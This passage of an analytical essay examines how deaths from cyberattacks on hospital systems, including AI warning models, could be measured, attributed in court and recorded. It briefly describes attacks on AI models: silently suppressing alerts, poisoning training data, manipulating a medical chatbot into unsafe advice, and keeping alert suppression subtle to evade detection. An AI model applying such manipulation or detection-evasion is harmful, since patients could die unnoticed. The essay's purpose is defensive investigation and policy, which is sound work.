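In all these cases, everyone knew the computers had failed, so people had a reason to ask whether the failure had harmed anyone. If an attacker silently suppressed a warning model's alerts, there might be no investigation.

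### What share of the deaths did the attack add?

Statistics can show that an attack added deaths without identifying any of the people who died because of it. The study of US hospitals under ransomware attack found that deaths among patients already admitted rose by 34 to 38 percent. At 36 percent, 136 patients die for every 100 who would have died anyway. The 36 extra deaths are about 26 percent of the total:

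Excess share = r / (1 + r) = 0.36 / 1.36 ≈ 0.26

Epidemiologists call this share the attributable fraction. We can't tell from the calculation which 36 of the 136 patients would have survived. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual for US judges, makes the same distinction. Epidemiology addresses whether something can cause a disease, which is a different question from whether it caused a particular person's disease.

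The 26 percent is uncertain, because the plausible range for the increase, about 10 to 60 percent, gives an excess share between 9 and 38 percent. Measured against the exposed patients' own, higher baseline, the increase was closer to 20 percent, which would make the excess share about 17 percent.

### Why the share is not one patient's probability

The chance that the attack caused a given death among the 136 could be higher than the excess share of 26 percent, because that share misses deaths that would have happened anyway but later. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if the harm would otherwise have come later or not at all. If the attack hastened 20 of the other 100 deaths, it was a cause of 56 of the 136, or 41 percent.

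*Years of Life Lost due to exposure* illustrates the problem with two imaginary pairs of twins. In each pair, one twin is exposed to a hazard and the other is not. In the first pair, the exposed twin dies and the unexposed twin dies later in the study. Both twins in the second pair survive. Each group has had one death when the study ends, so the excess share is zero, even though the exposure made one person die sooner.

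According to a view that Schneier quotes, German prosecutors would only have to prove that a patient died earlier because of the hack, even by a few hours. But an estimate of expected deaths normally ignores such a small difference.

An attack can also prevent deaths, for example when a hospital cancels risky operations. If the attack prevented 10 deaths and caused 46, the total would still rise from 100 to 136, but the attack would have caused 34 percent of those 136 deaths.

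Individual patients also differ from the average excess share of 26 percent. Suppose 90 of the 100 expected deaths are among patients whom the outage doesn't affect, and 10 are among patients who need urgent scans. If all 36 extra deaths are in the second group, its deaths rise from 10 to 46. The excess share is then 78 percent for patients who need urgent scans and zero for everyone else.

### The "more likely than not" test

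Civil courts normally require a claimant to show that the defendant's action more likely than not caused the harm, which means a probability above 50 percent. The excess share is above 50 percent when r is above 1, meaning the risk has more than doubled. The 1994 edition of the US judges' manual, as quoted by the lawyer Schachtman, therefore gave a doubling of risk as the threshold.

In *Epidemiological evidence in law*, Broadbent (2015) argues that a doubling of risk is enough but not necessary, because the excess share is only a lower bound on the probability of causation. If smokers are 20 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer, the probability that smoking caused a typical smoker's cancer is at least 95 percent. A 36 percent rise in deaths is less than a doubling, so on its own it neither proves nor disproves a family's case. The family would need evidence about the patient,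 such as a record of which treatment was delayed.

Some compensation systems have a lower threshold. *Individual causal attribution in occupational disease claims* (Ellenberg, Weber and colleagues, 2026) describes a construction worker with lung cancer whose exposure to silica dust had raised his risk by 80 percent. The paper attributes about 45 percent of the cause to his work, which fails a 50 percent test but passes a test of "substantial contribution", which it sets at 20 percent. An excess share of 26 percent would also pass the lower test, but one of 17 percent would not. Criminal courts require a much higher probability. *A review of causal inference in forensic medicine* reports that experts sometimes equate "beyond reasonable doubt" with a probability above 98 percent, but warns that such phrases can mislead courts.

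To estimate total deaths, an analyst should add up each death's probability of being due to an attack rather than count successful court cases. If 100 deaths each have a 26 percent chance of being due to an attack, the attack probably caused about 26 of them, but none would pass the courts' 50 percent test. If each has a 60 percent chance, all 100 would pass, although the attack probably caused only about 60.

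### When extra deaths disappear among ordinary ones

For a smaller effect, even the total can be impossible to measure. In the example of 400 hospitals that share one warning model, 1,800 patients would die without an attack, and the attack adds 54. The number of deaths varies by chance, with a standard deviation of roughly the square root of 1,800, or 42, so the attack's effect is only about 1.3 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 10 percent of the time.

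Researchers usually call an increase statistically significant only if it is at least about two standard deviations, which here is 83 extra deaths. If the attack really added 54 deaths on average, a study would reach that level only about one time in four. A finding of "no significant increase in deaths" would be very weak evidence that the attack had harmed nobody.

This calculation also assumes that researchers know exactly how many patients would have died without the attack. A bad week of influenza could easily raise deaths by 3 percent, as much as the attack does.

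Researchers would need to pool data from about five attacks of this size to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. At a single hospital, the attack adds 0.135 deaths to an expected 4.5, an increase too small to detect.

Looking only at the patients whom the missing alerts could have harmed is more effective. In the earlier sepsis example, these were the one in five high-risk patients who had sepsis and waited six hours because no alert came. The 400 hospitals would have about 1,600 such patients, and about 300 would die even with the alerts. If all 54 extra deaths were in this group, the increase would be 3.1 standard deviations, which is hard to dismiss as chance.

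To find those patients, investigators have to know who should have triggered an alert. They could rerun the model on the stored vital signs and compare its alerts with the ones staff received. That works only if the hospital has kept unaltered readings and the exact version of the model.

### Dividing ten deaths between two weaknesses

Suppose investigators establish that an attack on a warning model killed ten people. The attackers got in through an old supplier account that nobody had closed, and the hospital's computers then accepted a malicious update without checking where it came from. The attack needed both weaknesses, so closing the account would have saved all ten people, and so would checking the update. If we attribute to each weakness every death that fixing it would have prevented, the total is 20 deaths, twice as many as occurred.

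Medical statistics have the same problem. In a global study of deaths from oesophageal cancer, the shares attributed to smoking, alcohol, excess weight, a diet low in fruit and chewing tobacco added up to 115.8 percent, even before counting any other cause, according to *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*.

A Shapley division, a method from game theory, makes the shares add up to the true total. An analyst takes every order in which the weaknesses could be fixed and assigns each weakness the average number of deaths that fixing it prevents. If the hospital closes the account first, that saves ten people, and checking the update then saves nobody else. In the opposite order, checking the update saves all ten, so each weakness is assigned five deaths.

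The table compares this attack with one in which either weakness alone would have been enough.

| | Attack needs both weaknesses | Either weakness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented by closing the account only | 10 | 0 |
| Deaths prevented by checking updates only | 10 | 0 |
| Deaths prevented by doing both | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of the two separate counts | 20 | 0 |
| Shapley division | 5 each | 5 each |

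A hospital deciding what to repair should use the first three rows. If the attack needs both weaknesses, the hospital should fix whichever is cheaper, because that alone stops the attack. If either weakness is enough, fixing only one wastes money, because the attack would still work through the other. The Shapley division is a bad guide to repairs because it is the same in both columns.

Shapley shares are useful when they have to add up to the total. An insurer might divide a bill for damages between the supplier and the hospital, or a government might publish yearly deaths by type of weakness. The shares need not be equal. If the open account alone would have led to four deaths, the unchecked update alone to none, and both together to ten, the account is assigned seven deaths and the update three.

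The shares also depend on how finely somebody divides the list of weaknesses. If the supplier persuades the insurer that the unchecked update was two separate failures by the hospital, both necessary, the ten deaths are split three ways and the supplier's share falls from 5 deaths to 3.3, although nothing about the attack has changed. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* avoids part of this problem by giving combinations of causes their own share. That method would assign no deaths to the account or the update individually and all ten to their combination. This seems the most accurate description of the attack, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

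Criminal law may not need to divide responsibility for a death, because several people can each be fully responsible for it. Hartmann said that prosecutors can charge anyone who contributed to an attack, and his team was preparing to consider whether the Düsseldorf hospital's IT staff shared the blame.

### Why AI makes tracing harder

Investigators may no longer have the model that made the error. A supplier that updates its warning model every month may have replaced the manipulated version before anyone suspects an attack. Losing such evidence can leave the cause of a failure unknown, as happened after a death at Royal Papworth Hospital in England that didn't involve AI. A tube came loose from a device supporting a patient's heart, and the hospital threw the device away before independent experts could examine it. The coroner could not identify why the tube had come loose, according to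 *Family Calls For Lessons To Be Learned After Inquest Into Death* (Clarke, 2026), an account from the family's law firm.

Logs can be missing too. A hospital may record a model's score but not the readings the model received or the screen the nurse saw. Without all three, investigators can't tell whether an attacker falsified the input, changed the model or altered the display, which are different vulnerabilities that need different repairs.

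Language models add another difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question, so one safe answer in a rerun doesn't prove that the model gave safe advice at the time of the incident. But investigators can rerun a model hundreds of times with and without the attack, which they can't do with a patient. In the medical chatbot test by Lee and colleagues, 102 of 108 attacked conversations led to unsafe main recommendations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. By Broadbent's formula, the chance that the attack caused any one of those 102 unsafe recommendations is at least 96 percent. Rerunning the model can't show whether the recommendation then caused a death.

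The comparison is less conclusive when a model often makes mistakes anyway. Suppose a warning model normally misses 30 of every 100 deteriorating patients, and a subtle attack raises that to 45. Those 15 additional misses are only a third of the total, and each looks like an ordinary miss. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would probably prefer this to suppressing every alert.

Examining the model's internal workings may not show whether a vulnerability caused a death either. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) wrote that existing tools could not reliably explain why an AI system had produced a given output. He still recommended giving investigators some access to a model's internal workings, mainly to speed up their tests of its behaviour.

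Many weaknesses in AI have no entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. If poisoned training data affected models in three hospitals, each hospital might describe the problem in its own words, and nobody would realise that the three reports were about the same problem.

### What incident records contain and what they need

US health care providers have to report data breaches and the number of people whose information was exposed. The 374 ransomware attacks on care providers between 2016 and 2021 exposed the records of nearly 42 million people, according to SecureWorld. The reports don't include deaths, so researchers had to look for those in Medicare bills. The AI incident records behind the *CORTEX* scoring system have a different gap, since they leave out systems that had no incident.

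Reporting rules written for AI mostly cover the largest general-purpose models. California's SB 53, for example, covers injuries and deaths that follow unauthorised access to such a model's weights, so it does not apply to a typical hospital warning model.

Ortega's proposal is broader in one respect, because it would also cover events that have not yet harmed anyone. Before releasing one of the most advanced AI systems, a company would write down why it believes the system poses no unacceptable risk to national security. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would count as an incident, and the company would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could investigate the cause and require all relevant companies to fix the same problem. Ortega modelled the proposal on US rules for aviation, nuclear power and biological research.

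The proposal excludes hospital AI, but the definition would suit it well. A supplier might claim that staff will notice missing alerts within six hours. If staff took ten hours in a drill, that would be a reportable incident, even though no patient was in danger. Such reports would provide evidence about Q, the chance that nobody catches a failure in time, long before there were enough deaths to study.

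For deaths, a useful record would need to contain more than a description of the attack.

| What to record | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model, with its version and settings | Rerunning it with and without the attack |
| The model's inputs and outputs, and what staff saw | Finding the patients who should have had an alert |
| Every weakness and failed safeguard, under shared names | Comparing repairs and counting each death once |
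| Everyone exposed, including those who came to no harm | Estimating N, b and r |
| Other causes of each death, and the chance that the patient would have lived | Adding up probabilities instead of court verdicts |
| Failed attempts and near misses | Estimating A, P and Q |

Much of this information is sensitive. King's College Hospital had a legitimate reason to withhold the other causes of its patient's death, and a supplier may not want to publish a weakness that other hospitals have not yet fixed. A regulator could collect the full records in confidence and publish only the totals, as long as independent researchers could check how it calculated them.
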